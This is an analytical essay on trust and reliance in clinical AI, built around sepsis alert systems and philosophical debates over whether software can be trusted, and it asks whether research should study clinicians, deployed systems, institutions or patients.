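# Trust in clinical AI and whether to study clinicians, systems, institutions or patients

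## Who depends on whom when AI advises a clinician

Clinical AI is software that informs a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a treatment decision. Developers build it by machine learning, which means fitting a mathematical model to the records of past patients and then applying it to new ones. A hospital may use one model to read X-rays, another to suggest a drug dose and a third to estimate which patients are about to get worse. Most research on whether clinicians trust this software has looked at one doctor or nurse and one piece of advice, but other people also have a stake in the outcome.

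Suppose a nurse in an emergency department opens the record of an elderly man who came in with a cough. An on-screen alert warns that he is at risk of severe sepsis and lists the main reasons for his risk score. Sepsis is a disordered response to infection that damages the body's own organs. It kills about 11 million people a year, and antibiotics and fluids do more good the earlier they start. The nurse can answer that she suspects no infection, that tests or treatment are already under way, or that she will notify the doctor immediately, which she can do by message from the alert itself. The patient is invented, but the alert comes from a real system, COMPOSER, which Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied in two emergency departments at UC San Diego in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*.

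The patient depends on everyone else involved, and has probably met only the doctor and the nurse. The doctor depends on the nurse, because an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at once and would see the alert only with the right chart open. The San Diego team sent the alert to nurses for that reason. The nurse depends on the hospital, which decides who receives the alert, how high a score triggers it and what staff must do next. The hospital depends on its record software company, here Epic, to show the alert in the right chart, and on the model's developer to build a model that works. In San Diego the developers were the university's own researchers, but many other hospitals use a sepsis model supplied by Epic, which then fills both roles. The last party is the regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras,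 2026), by two of its officials, lists software that detects sepsis from patient data and raises an alarm as a medical device.

Developers also depend on the hospital to keep supplying the model with sound data and to watch its results, because a model can get worse as a hospital's patients or treatments change. The San Diego team tracked the incoming data on a dashboard and checked the model's accuracy biweekly.

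### How the advice arrives

Every hour, COMPOSER's cloud platform pulls each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medications from the record. A neural network uses them to calculate a risk score for sepsis beginning within the next four hours. If the data differ too much from the training cases, the software marks the patient "indeterminate" and makes no prediction. If the score passes the threshold, an alert box appears the next time a nurse opens the chart.

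Older alerts ran on rules that people wrote by hand. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study at a community hospital, describes an earlier pop-up there that fired whenever a patient met at least two criteria for body-wide inflammation and one for organ dysfunction. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, gives an example of what a learned model can add. A patient's heart rate rises from 87 to 92 to 107 to 125 over six hours, and only the last reading sets off an alarm. A model could connect the earlier rise with one episode of vomiting, a borderline fever and an old wound infection that the patient forgot to mention.

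The same kind of prediction can reach a clinician in different ways, and the hospital's choice determines who can question it before anyone acts on it. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes Sepsis Watch, a program at Duke University Hospital in which a nurse from the rapid response team (staff who go to patients in sudden decline) monitors the whole emergency department on a tablet and phones the doctor about anyone at high risk. At UCHealth in Colorado, nurses in a remote center receive the alerts, check the chart or look into the room by camera, and then decide whether to contact the bedside team (The Colorado Sun, 2023). *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a trial of a system that calls the rapid response team automatically,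 with no nurse in between.

### Trust and reliance

The usual starting point for defining trust is Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine, though philosophers dispute whether anyone can trust a machine in the full sense.

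Each part of the definition narrows what counts as trust. Trust is an *attitude*. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behavior if circumstances allow. Other researchers place trust at the intention and define it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable. A conference paper by Wisniewski and colleagues uses the example of a car's navigation system, where the attitude is the expectation that the system will get the driver there on time, and the intention is the willingness to take the route it suggests. Trust also requires a *goal*. The nurse wants to catch sepsis early without calling the doctor unnecessarily, and if the software had no bearing on that, the question of trusting it would not arise. Trust requires *uncertainty*, because a nurse who already knew whether the man had sepsis would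 not need the score. It also requires *vulnerability*, meaning that the person could lose something if the agent fails.

Vulnerability is the part of trust that is hardest to apply to a hospital. The nurse risks a reprimand, a lawsuit or a bad conscience, but the patient with the cough, who never sees the alert, risks his life.

Reliance means acting on the advice, whatever one's attitude toward it. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not guarantee it. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Clinicians may also have to act on advice they don't trust. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, relays the account of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in Sacramento who was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because the algorithm had not accounted for her patient's leukemia. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol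 for any patient with a sepsis flag, and she needed a doctor's approval to override it. A nurse who complies in that position relies on the AI without trusting it, and a researcher who saw only her actions would wrongly conclude that she trusted it.

Asking for advice is a separate step from relying on it, though studies sometimes count both as reliance. COMPOSER's box appears without anyone asking for it. A doctor who types a question about a patient's record into a chatbot has asked for advice, but may still ignore the answer. The terms for these steps are inconsistent. Browne, Bakker and colleagues, in *Trust in Clinical AI*, use "reliance" for asking for a recommendation and "compliance" for following it, while Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, use the two words the other way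 round. It is simpler to use "asking" for the request and "reliance" for acting on the answer.

### Too much, too little and about right

Clinicians' trust in an AI should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how good the AI is at the task. Asan, Bayrak and Choudhury (2020) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Trust in Healthcare* that a clinician with the greatest possible trust would accept every output, including the wrong ones. Lee and See draw calibrated trust as a diagonal line on a graph, with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Points above the line are overtrust and those below it are distrust.

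COMPOSER's developers set its alert threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases, so about one case in five produces no alert. Earlier work had found that about 20% of alerts at that setting were correct. A nurse with calibrated trust would therefore treat an alert as a good reason to check the patient, but would not assume that a patient without an alert is free of sepsis. Nurses responded to over half of the alerts by promising to notify a doctor. That is far more than the share of correct alerts, but it does not prove that they trusted the software too much, because a needless message takes only a minute or two, while a missed case of sepsis can be fatal.

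The right level of trust in a model can also change. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% in the first wave of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The patients were sicker, which explains some of the rise, but a sudden change in the mix of patients can also make a model less accurate. A level of trust that was about right for a nurse in February 2020 could have been far too high or too low by April.

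Over-reliance means accepting wrong AI advice that one could have rejected. An emergency doctor at Duke told Sandhu and colleagues that many of the false alarms from Sepsis Watch were for patients with a flare-up of chronic lung disease. A doctor who treated such a patient for sepsis because of the alert, even though the lung disease was plain in the chart, would be over-relying on it.

The opposite mistake is under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring correct advice that would have helped. An emergency physician told Scientific American that some older sepsis alerts were false so often that clinicians switched them off without acknowledging them. This was under-reliance only when the alert was correct, and the clinicians had no quick way to tell which ones were. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of health professionals' views, also lists frequent false alarms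 and the resulting fatigue among their reasons for distrusting such systems.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It is one possible cause of over-reliance; others include a hospital rule or a fear of being sued. Separating the two terms is therefore more useful than treating them as synonyms, as Browne and colleagues do. Faruq and Deoras divide the errors that result from the bias into commission (following incorrect advice) and omission (failing to act because no prompt came). They add that the bias grows when clinicians have little time to consider other information. In the night-shift case, a nurse who saw no box on the screen and stopped wondering about the man's fever would be making an error of omission.

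Researchers developed most of this vocabulary before clinical AI, to study autopilots, ships and factories. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Fitts, working on air traffic control, listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. Lee and See open their review with pilots who let an autopilot fly an Airbus A320 into a crash, a cruise ship that drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system failed, and paper-mill workers who refused to use automatic controllers that could have helped them. Asan and colleagues warn that those machines were more predictable than AI, which may respond differently to the same input, but they also note that regulators had approved several medical models with "locked" algorithms, which always return the same output for the same input. A larger difference is that pilots share the danger of a crash, whereas a clinician's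 mistake harms a patient, who usually lacks the expertise to judge the AI's advice and may not know that the clinician received any.

### The unit of analysis

With this many parties, a study has to settle its unit of analysis, which is the kind of thing, such as a clinician or a hospital, that its conclusion is about. This can differ from what the researchers observed. Sandhu and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and eight nurses, but their main conclusions concern the Sepsis Watch program and what helped or hindered it.

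A study can also be about something other than what the researchers randomized. *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems* randomized the route by which alerts went out in an intensive care unit at the Mayo Clinic in Florida. The researchers observed each clinician for one 12-hour shift to learn about the delivery methods. Boussina and colleagues randomized nothing. They compared 6,217 patients with sepsis before and after COMPOSER went live to judge the deployed system, meaning the model together with the data feeds, record software, staff and procedures through which people use it. This is a lot of evidence about one deployed system in those two departments, but it cannot show how much the results would vary between hospitals.

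There are four main candidates for the unit of analysis in research on trust in clinical AI.

| Unit of analysis | Question a study can answer | In the night-shift case |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Do clinicians accept good advice and reject bad advice? | Does the nurse act on the right alerts? |
| Deployed system | What happens to care when the model goes into use in a particular place? | Do patients with sepsis get antibiotics sooner? |
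| Institution | How do hospitals and regulators choose, test and oversee AI? | Who set the threshold, and who checks that it still suits this hospital's patients? |
| Patient | What do patients expect of care that AI has influenced, and when do they accept it? | Would the man want to know that software prompted his treatment? |

Researchers would see different things in the same event depending on whether they studied clinicians, systems, institutions or patients. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when software flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure for sepsis. Following protocol, the charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs, and refused. The charge nurse insisted,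 citing the alert, until a doctor overheard them and ordered a drug that raised the woman's blood pressure without the extra fluid. This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment. If it is accurate, researchers studying clinicians would record that Hart resisted the advice and the charge nurse followed it. Those studying the deployed system would find that the flag may have been right about sepsis and that the danger came from the protocol attached to it. Those studying the institution would ask who wrote that protocol and whether it made any exception for failing kidneys, and those studying patients would ask whether the woman knew that software had any part in the dispute about her treatment.

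## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Lee and See's definition allows the trusted agent to be a machine. Many philosophers think this is a mistake, and that a nurse can rely on software but can trust only people. The dispute matters for research because it affects how to interpret clinicians' reports that they trust an AI. If nobody can trust software, a nurse who says she trusts the sepsis alert means either that she expects it to work or that she trusts someone behind it, such as the company or the hospital.

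Suppose an emergency department's sepsis model has worked well for two years, and a nurse there has learned from experience when it is right. The vendor then installs a new version. It mentions the update in a notice to the hospital's IT department, which doesn't tell the emergency staff, and the alert box looks the same as before. The new version misses more cases of sepsis in elderly patients with lung disease. A week later, a man in that group comes in with a cough. No alert appears, so the nurse turns to other patients, and he gets antibiotics several hours late. The positions differ on whether anyone has let the nurse or the patient down, and if so, who.

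Medical software changes after hospitals start using it. *Trust in Medical AI*, an article on diabetes apps, describes a recent framework from the US Food and Drug Administration that allows makers of AI-driven medical products to keep refining them, subject to safeguards.

### Motives and obligations

*Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) makes an influential argument against trusting medical AI. It compares two men who rely on other people. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave home at 9 a.m. every Monday for a month, and his plan depends on her doing so again. Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness, goes to the family doctor who has supported him for 15 years, confident that she will help. It would be odd to say that Stan trusts Jane, even though he relies on her.

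Hatherley draws on two explanations of the difference between trust and reliance. Some philosophers hold that trust requires a belief about motives. I must believe that the person I trust takes my interests into account because they are mine, according to Russell Hardin, or that she bears me goodwill, according to Annette Baier and Karen Jones. Hardin wrote that he "would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton", even one built to serve his interests. Other philosophers hold that trust involves a belief about what someone *ought* to do, as well as a prediction of what she will do. Brendan's doctor has a duty to try to help him, and he can blame her if she doesn't. Software has no motives and nobody can sensibly blame it, so on either explanation it can be reliable but never trustworthy. Hatherley thinks it makes no more sense to trust an AI than to trust the sun to rise.

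Hatherley also argues that if AI comes to outperform doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatments, doctors will have an obligation to defer to it, because they should follow the more accurate source. Patients would then depend on software for judgments they used to entrust to a doctor. They would lose part of a relationship that is valuable in itself and that makes them more willing to reveal sensitive information and stick to a treatment. When Hatherley wrote, the evidence that AI matched doctors was thin. A review he cites searched 31,587 articles and found only 14 that compared the two on the same test data. But his argument is about what follows if AI does outperform doctors, so it becomes more pressing as the software improves.

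Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reaches the same conclusion about AI in general. He also thinks talk of trusting AI is harmful, because it treats software as a responsible party and so excuses the people who develop and deploy it.

If Hatherley and Ryan are right, the updated sepsis model has betrayed nobody. *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, an article on clinicians' reasoning, says that a colleague who fails us has betrayed us, whereas a bridge that collapses has only failed. The patient may still have a complaint against people. Hatherley says that after a fatal misdiagnosis one would look to the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. He does not say how to choose among them, and in a footnote he sets aside trust in groups and institutions. His argument therefore rules out betrayal by the software but leaves open whether the patient had trusted the hospital, and whether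 an IT department that ignored a notice can betray that trust.

### Trust as reliance with less checking

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò wrote *Trust does not need to be human* (2020) as a direct reply to Hatherley. They describe a doctor who begins by checking an AI's answers. After enough cases she has formed beliefs about how well it performs and what errors it tends to make, and from then on she uses it without updating those beliefs. They call this *simple trust*, meaning that she is ready to rely on the tool while spending little time or effort on monitoring it. Because simple trust is a fact about the doctor, it requires no goodwill or obligation from the software. In *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (2019), they had proposed a layered model of trust in AI. In its fullest form, *paradigmatic trust*, the doctor stops monitoring the system and also judges it to be trustworthy.

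Researchers could observe simple trust, for instance by counting how often a doctor opens the chart to verify an alert. Simple trust is uncomfortably close to automation bias, because the two differ only in whether the doctor still needed the checks she stopped making.

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical debate, question whether simple trust is anything more than reliance. People rely on many things without checking them, so it is unclear why giving up checks should turn reliance into trust. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* treats all reliance as trust, with the level of trust reflecting how efficiently the person relies. This view would implausibly count nurses as trusting a sepsis protocol that they follow only because the hospital orders them to, at least if reliance covers acting on advice for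 any reason.

In the update case, the nurse's beliefs are about a version of the model that the hospital no longer runs. She had stopped checking because of good evidence, and the company made that evidence worthless without telling her. Simple trust describes this damage well, but Nickel (2022) points out in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence* that if trust is only the clinician's own decision to stop checking, she has only herself to blame when that decision proves unwise. That is hard to accept here, because a missed case produces no alert for her to check, and one nurse sees too few patients with sepsis to notice a modest fall in accuracy.

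A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports a more cautious view of paradigmatic trust. On this view, medical AI still has too many problems, starting with robustness, for clinicians to be justified in giving up monitoring yet, except perhaps in some very simple uses. Explanations of the AI's outputs do not remove the need for monitoring.

### Whether the distinction matters

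One of Mainz's (2023) three objections to Hatherley, in *Medical AI*, is that the distinction between trust and reliability hardly matters. Mainz argues that people mostly want accurate and consistent output from medical AI, and that criticizing it for being untrustworthy is like criticizing a beloved vintage sports car for not loving its owner back. On this view, the update was bad because the alerts got worse, and asking whether anyone was betrayed adds nothing.

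It does add something, though. Suppose the old model had become less accurate because a new infection reached the city. The patient would have suffered the same delay, and the accuracy figures would be the same. But he would have less to complain about than when a company changes the model and a hospital tells no one.

Mainz also argues that not every philosophical account limits trustworthiness to people. He cites Mark Coeckelbergh, who says that calling an artificial agent trustworthy means that people believe it will do what it is supposed to do. Taken literally, this definition implies that the sepsis model would have stayed trustworthy after the update until somebody noticed the missed cases.

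*Intentional machines*, by Starke and colleagues, defends trust in medical AI differently, by attributing a minimal kind of agency to the software. According to Durán and Pozzi, Starke and colleagues use the comparison of a Berlin door key, which its owner cannot pull out without locking the door. The key helps get people to lock up, and in that weak sense it acts. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such weak agency is enough for responsibility. If the sepsis model produced an apology for the late antibiotics, for example, it would not be taking responsibility for them.

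Mainz's remaining objection is more useful for the update case. Hatherley holds that a patient who trusts a doctor places her under an obligation, as long as she knows of the trust and it is neither misguided nor unwelcome. Mainz offers a counterexample in which Smith, a Jehovah's Witness, will survive surgery only with a blood transfusion from his daughter. Smith refuses, and trusts his doctor not to tell his atheist wife that a transfusion was possible. The doctor welcomes this trust and stays silent, and Smith dies. Mainz finds it implausible that Smith's trust morally obliged the doctor to stay silent, whatever the law says about confidentiality.

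Many doctors would disagree, since they regard confidentiality as a moral duty too. Hatherley could reply that the duty existed but other duties outweighed it. The general point still seems right, because a nurse's confidence in an alert cannot by itself create a duty for a programmer who has never heard of her. Any duty the company had to warn her would come from something the company did.

### Discretionary authority

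On Nickel's account, the company invited her trust. He holds that a clinician trusts an AI application when she is disposed to give it *discretionary authority*, the power to settle, within a limited domain, a question that fixed rules leave open. A clinician who used to decide from the chart and her own observations whether a frail patient should have a treatment may come to decide largely by a color-coded risk score. This counts as trust only if she expects the score to be good and thinks it ought to be, because that is what the software is for. If she hands over the question merely because she has no other option, she does not trust the software.

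The software cannot owe the clinician anything, so Nickel calls it the object of an obligation but not the bearer. It ought to work, and the people who design and deploy it have a duty to make sure that it does. They owe this to the clinician because they invited her to hand over part of her judgment. Some developers invite trust deliberately, and Nickel quotes advice to practitioners that presenting an AI as a humanoid or a loyal pet will help people to trust it at first. Mainz's objection that trust alone creates no duties largely does not apply here, because the duty comes from the invitation.

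Nickel leaves open whether trust in the software is only trust in these people. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* takes this reductive view, stating that talk of trusting AI is a metaphor for trusting those who design or use it. One difficulty is that the nurse has never met them. Nickel responds with the example of a person in quarantine who orders goods online and comes to trust whoever brings the parcels, without knowing whether it is one courier or several. Another is that she judges the software's results, not its makers, and good engineers can produce bad software. On this point he compares the makers to a composer, whom a listener judges only through the music.

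Durán and Pozzi argue that engineers may be unable to foresee how a system that keeps learning will behave, so it is unclear whether they have betrayed anyone when it errs. Neither comparison solves this problem. The sepsis update is an easier case, because somebody chose to install it and could have tested it first.

Nickel proposes four questions for deciding whether a clinician's trust is well placed:

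1. Over what question does the clinician give the AI authority?
2. Are there good reasons for giving it, such as greater accuracy, lower costs or more consistent decisions?
3. Does the clinician have access to those same reasons?
4. Does the authority have proper limits?

The model helps the emergency department decide which patients need a check for sepsis. The nurse had seen it give good results for two years, which was a reason to let it help. After the update, that reason no longer holds for elderly patients with lung disease, and she has no way to find out. She may also have given the model too much authority from the start, if she treated the absence of an alert as proof that a patient had no infection. On this account, the company has let her down, and so has the hospital, which gave her the software and did not pass on the notice. The patient has a claim too, since Nickel thinks that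 people who foster such expectations owe due care to both clinicians and patients.

Nickel's definition has gained some acceptance outside philosophy. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, which reports the work of an international expert panel, defines trust in nearly the same way, as giving an AI system discretionary power over a specific health care task.

### Reasons to believe the output

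Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask when a doctor is justified in believing an AI's output if nobody can follow how the software reached it. They object to the common answer of adding a second program to show which features of the case produced the result, because that program may be as hard to check as the first. If a heat map suggests that the shape of a mole led to a diagnosis of melanoma, the doctor still needs a reason to believe the heat map.

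Their alternative is *computational reliabilism*, which Durán and Nico Formanek first developed for computer simulations. A doctor may believe an output because it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if the process is a black box. Put as a probability, the next set of results is more likely to be trustworthy if the process is reliable than if an unreliable process got the earlier results right by luck. Four kinds of evidence can show that a process is reliable:

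- verification and validation, which compare the program's answers with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result depends on the core of the model or on some poor simplification in it;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
- expert knowledge, meaning the judgment of specialists who evaluate and approve the system.

Computational reliabilism is compatible with defining trust as reduced monitoring, since Ferrario and Loi (2022) mention it as a way to justify the belief that an AI is trustworthy.

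A doctor who is justified in believing a model's output must still decide what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a model that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once as a precaution, while others would wait for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can believe the model, and making it more accurate would not by itself show which group weighs the risks correctly.

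In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply that an algorithm may be reliable at one place and time but not at others. They imagine a model that has correctly learned to expect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed, but the model may still overrate the severity of cancers in that area, and some patients will have needless surgery. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomized trials, not the four kinds of evidence above, would expose the overtreatment. Durán and Jongsma accept part of this. They note that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

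An update can cause the same problem overnight. The validation, robustness tests and track record all belong to the old version of the sepsis model, so they no longer support the nurse's belief, even though she can see no change. Computational reliabilism concerns the justification of beliefs, so it does not imply that anyone has betrayed her. But whether her belief is justified depends on other people's work, because developers and hospital specialists validate the software and record its failures.

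Durán and Pozzi place this theory inside a larger definition, in which trust is reliance plus an "extra factor" such as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. They regroup the evidence for reliability under three headings: the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice behind it, and the debates through which scientists and others come to accept it. They warn that when there is too little evidence, people give too much weight to the few indicators available, as when a hospital knows only the vendor's accuracy figure. They find problems with every existing attempt to apply the extra factor to AI, and they recommend establishing reliability first. Their account therefore doesn't settle whether the sepsis update was a betrayal or only a failure.

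Philosophers also distinguish whether a system deserves trust from whether a person has good reasons for trusting or distrusting it. Combining trust or distrust, a deserving or undeserving system, and a good or bad reason gives eight cases. Only two are sound: trusting a deserving system for a good reason, and distrusting an undeserving one for a good reason. Before last week's update, the nurse trusted the sepsis model because of its record. Suppose a colleague distrusted it because she disliked the company's chief executive. After the update, the colleague's distrust is correct by luck, and the nurse's trust is mistaken even though the model's record had been an excellent reason for it. A study that only compared clinicians' trust with the model's accuracy would rate the colleague as the better judge.

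### Rules before trust

Governments and companies worry about the public's supposed lack of trust in medical AI. In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021) argue that asking for more trust is at best ineffective and at worst dangerous. Trust leaves people vulnerable because they depend on someone else's goodwill, and the public has little evidence of goodwill from the technology companies now entering health care. Their main example is care.data, an English scheme to reuse family doctors' records for research and other purposes, which failed after objections about privacy and commercial use. They disagree with the common use of care.data as a warning about the damage done by losing public trust, and argue that the public had raised real concerns that officials had not taken seriously.

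They propose to aim instead for reliance, which here means depending on someone's predictable behavior rather than acting on advice. A company behaves predictably when doing so is in its interest, partly because it wants to avoid penalties. That calls for enforceable rules, contracts and systems of accountability. Voluntary codes of ethics cannot replace these because they give little reassurance to anyone who does not already trust the company. They also cite legal scholars who found that gaps in English law seemed to protect technology companies while leaving clinicians answerable for defects in the AI they used.

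For the sepsis model, then, the important question is what the rules required. If the company had a duty to test each new version and warn the staff, it broke a rule, and someone should be able to hold it to account. If no such rule existed, the government and its regulators had already failed the patient before the company changed anything, and would have failed him even if the new version had worked perfectly. The weakness of this position is that the public must now depend on regulators. Kerasidou and colleagues themselves quote the head of NHSX, the technology unit of England's health service, who in 2020 found "gaps" and "lots of regulators on the pitch".

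### What each position would have researchers study

| Position | Proper object of trust | What researchers would need to study |
|---|---|---|
| Hatherley | People, above all the doctor | Whether patients' relationships with doctors change as AI takes over judgments |
| Ferrario and colleagues | The software, as one clinician uses it | How much a clinician checks the AI, and whether that is enough |
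| Mainz | Possibly the software, but its reliability matters more | How accurate and consistent the tool is |
| Nickel | The software, and through it the designers and deployers | Which decisions clinicians hand over, and what developers and hospitals do to deserve it |
| Durán and Jongsma | The results of a reliable process | The evidence of reliability at each hospital, and who keeps it up to date |
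| Kerasidou and colleagues | Nobody, until enforceable rules are in place | Laws, regulators, contracts and liability |

Only Kerasidou and colleagues begin with institutions. Ferrario and colleagues focus on the clinician and the tool, and Mainz focuses mainly on the tool. That might be enough if neither the model nor the hospital's patients ever changed. Nickel, like Durán and Jongsma, also writes mostly about a clinician using an AI, but anyone applying their tests to the sepsis update would have to find out what the company and the hospital did.

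Durán and Pozzi expect that philosophers could extend the idea of trust from individuals to bodies such as the World Health Organization without much trouble, but they leave AI's effect on trust in institutions to further research. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026) take a step in that direction in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, which treats trustworthiness as a property of a whole network of people and AI. If they are right, the sepsis system could become less trustworthy without any change to its code, for example if the hospital laid off the only person who read the update notices.

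## The argument for looking beyond the individual clinician

The nurse in the update example had good reason to trust the sepsis model, and her trust became misplaced because a notice went to another department. Researchers who showed her the alert box and recorded her answers would not have learned where the notice went.

Browne and colleagues turned this kind of gap into a general argument in 2022. They wrote that most researchers on trust in clinical AI watch a clinician's first encounter with a prototype outside the clinic. These researchers often want to know whether explainable AI, which shows users some explanation of its outputs, changes how far the clinician trusts it. Browne and colleagues would make the whole deployment process the unit of analysis, from the choice of the development team to the audits that continue once the AI is in use. They collected no new data and illustrated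 their argument with other teams' interviews and case reports. Three of the five authors worked at Philips, the medical technology company.

### Where a clinician's trust comes from

They borrow Hoff and Bashir's division of trust into three kinds. *Dispositional trust* is a person's general tendency to trust, which varies with age, culture and personality. *Situational trust* depends on circumstances such as workload, the difficulty of the task and how much attention the person has to spare. *Learned trust* comes from what the person knows about the system, both from before using it and from using it. A nurse may be wary of all software, rely on the sepsis alert anyway at 4 a.m. with a full waiting room, and have grown more confident in it over two years. In an experiment, random assignment balances dispositions across the groups, the researchers usually fix the situation, and a single session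 leaves little time to learn.

Clinicians also judge one another's trust in AI. A doctor who gets a call about an alert may know that one nurse passes on every alert while another checks the chart before calling, and he will respond faster to the second. Browne and colleagues call this "meta trust", meaning trust that a colleague's trust in the machine is appropriate. They add that a senior clinician's opinion of an AI influences the rest of the team. A study of a single clinician using an AI alone cannot capture these effects.

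### Five stages of deployment

*Before development*, clinicians already have expectations from older systems, industry news and gossip. Browne and colleagues say that researchers rarely take these into account, but this is less true than it was. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, 11 of which had measured clinicians' attitudes beforehand. Only one of the 11 found that those attitudes made no difference to decisions. A hospital whose last sepsis alert went off constantly would want to know whether that experience shaped its clinicians' attitudes, but a questionnaire can record an attitude without showing where it came from.

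*During development*, clinicians judge the people and the data behind the model. When Cai and colleagues interviewed pathologists, some would not trust an AI unless well-respected clinicians had made the judgments it learned from. They viewed the source of its training data much like the place where a colleague had trained. Involving clinicians early gives them a say in which tasks the software takes over and teaches them its limits before they depend on it. Clinicians trust the software less if they suspect that its developers want to replace them. The prototype in a typical experiment has no such development history. In 12 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, the researchers decided what the "AI" would advise, so there was no working model, and participants had no real developers or training data to trust.

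The next way to build trust is *generating evidence*. Trials, peer-reviewed papers and regulatory approval can all raise trust, and so can a "clinical champion", a respected insider who vouches for the project. In a survey about BoneXpert, which estimates bone age from X-rays, 71% of radiologists named performance data and peer-reviewed publications as the most important grounds for trusting it. Clinicians in a study of antidepressant decisions told Jacobs and colleagues that they did not expect to decide whether to trust the software each time it made a recommendation. They didn't have time, and wanted randomized trials to settle the question in advance. This complicates experiments, because a participant who knows of no trial has to judge each piece of advice on the spot.

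*During use*, trust changes with training and with how the AI performs on local patients. Clinicians who had to work out a system on their own trusted it less. Poor image quality severely limited the use of a deep learning system for eye images, a problem that a laboratory test on clean images would not reveal. In the BoneXpert survey, 48% of radiologists said that the software's automatic rejection of unsuitable X-rays was important to their trust. Researchers could study some of this with clinicians at a screen over a long enough period, but only one of the 45 studies followed changes over time, and none gave clinicians feedback on performance.

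*After deployment*, someone has to keep checking the model and correcting it as patients and medical knowledge change. The team behind Duke's Sepsis Watch followed the principle "you build it, you own it". The update example belongs at this stage, long after an experiment would have ended, and Browne and colleagues give it a single paragraph.

Browne and colleagues say they want calibrated trust, but much of what they list would simply raise trust. A famous brand, a popular champion and regular friendly meetings would make clinicians trust a bad model as readily as a good one. The effect of published trials, local accuracy figures and training in the model's weaknesses should instead depend on how good the model is. Browne and colleagues do not separate these two groups, and they leave measuring trust at each stage to future work. They make a good case that trust forms at all five stages,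 but a much weaker one about which stages help to calibrate it.

### Answering to colleagues

Browne and colleagues mainly extend the period of study. In *Holding AI to Account*, Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022) look at the people a clinician has to answer to. They argue that members of an organization trust one another partly because each can explain their actions in terms the others accept as the right way of doing things there. They call this *organizational accountability*. A clinician who acts on an AI's output has to explain herself in the same way, so the output becomes part of her explanation, and her reputation suffers if that explanation is poor.

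Their evidence comes from three studies in which researchers watched people diagnose breast cancer and plan its treatment. In the UK screening program, two radiologists read each mammogram. The first recorded a decision on a form, with a short comment for a colleague who had the same training. In treatment meetings, the responsible clinician gave the patient's history, the radiologist showed the images, the pathologist reported on the tissue, and the clinician wrote down the decision as the discussion ended. Anyone who questioned the decision later could find out how the team had reached it.

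A prototype meant to replace the first radiologist did not fit this routine. It marked suspicious areas on the mammogram but gave no reasons, so the radiologists had to supply them. One dismissed a whole row of marks because "they're all on innocent things". Another time, a radiologist recognized a mark as a flaw in the image, of a kind the computer often marked along the edge of the film. With experience, the radiologists built up a "biography" of how the software tended to behave. Procter and colleagues expect such a biography to be partial and inaccurate because it came from watching the software, not from knowing how it worked.

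The sepsis nurse is in a similar position when she phones the doctor. "The computer flagged him" gives no reason for concern beyond the alert itself, and whether that is enough depends on the hospital. Where the protocol requires her to call, she needs no further justification. Elsewhere, she may have to find a sign of infection in the chart before she dares to call. Two nurses who trust the software equally could therefore behave quite differently.

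The mammography results date back to 2002, and Procter and colleagues expect readers to object to their age. They reply that the need to justify decisions to colleagues persists as technologies change, which seems right. They also say that the prototype failed to show improvements in real settings, and never came into use, partly because it could not explain its behavior. This is less convincing, because watching radiologists can show that they struggled to explain the marks, but not that better explanations would have made the prototype succeed.

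### Webs of trust and pathways to harm

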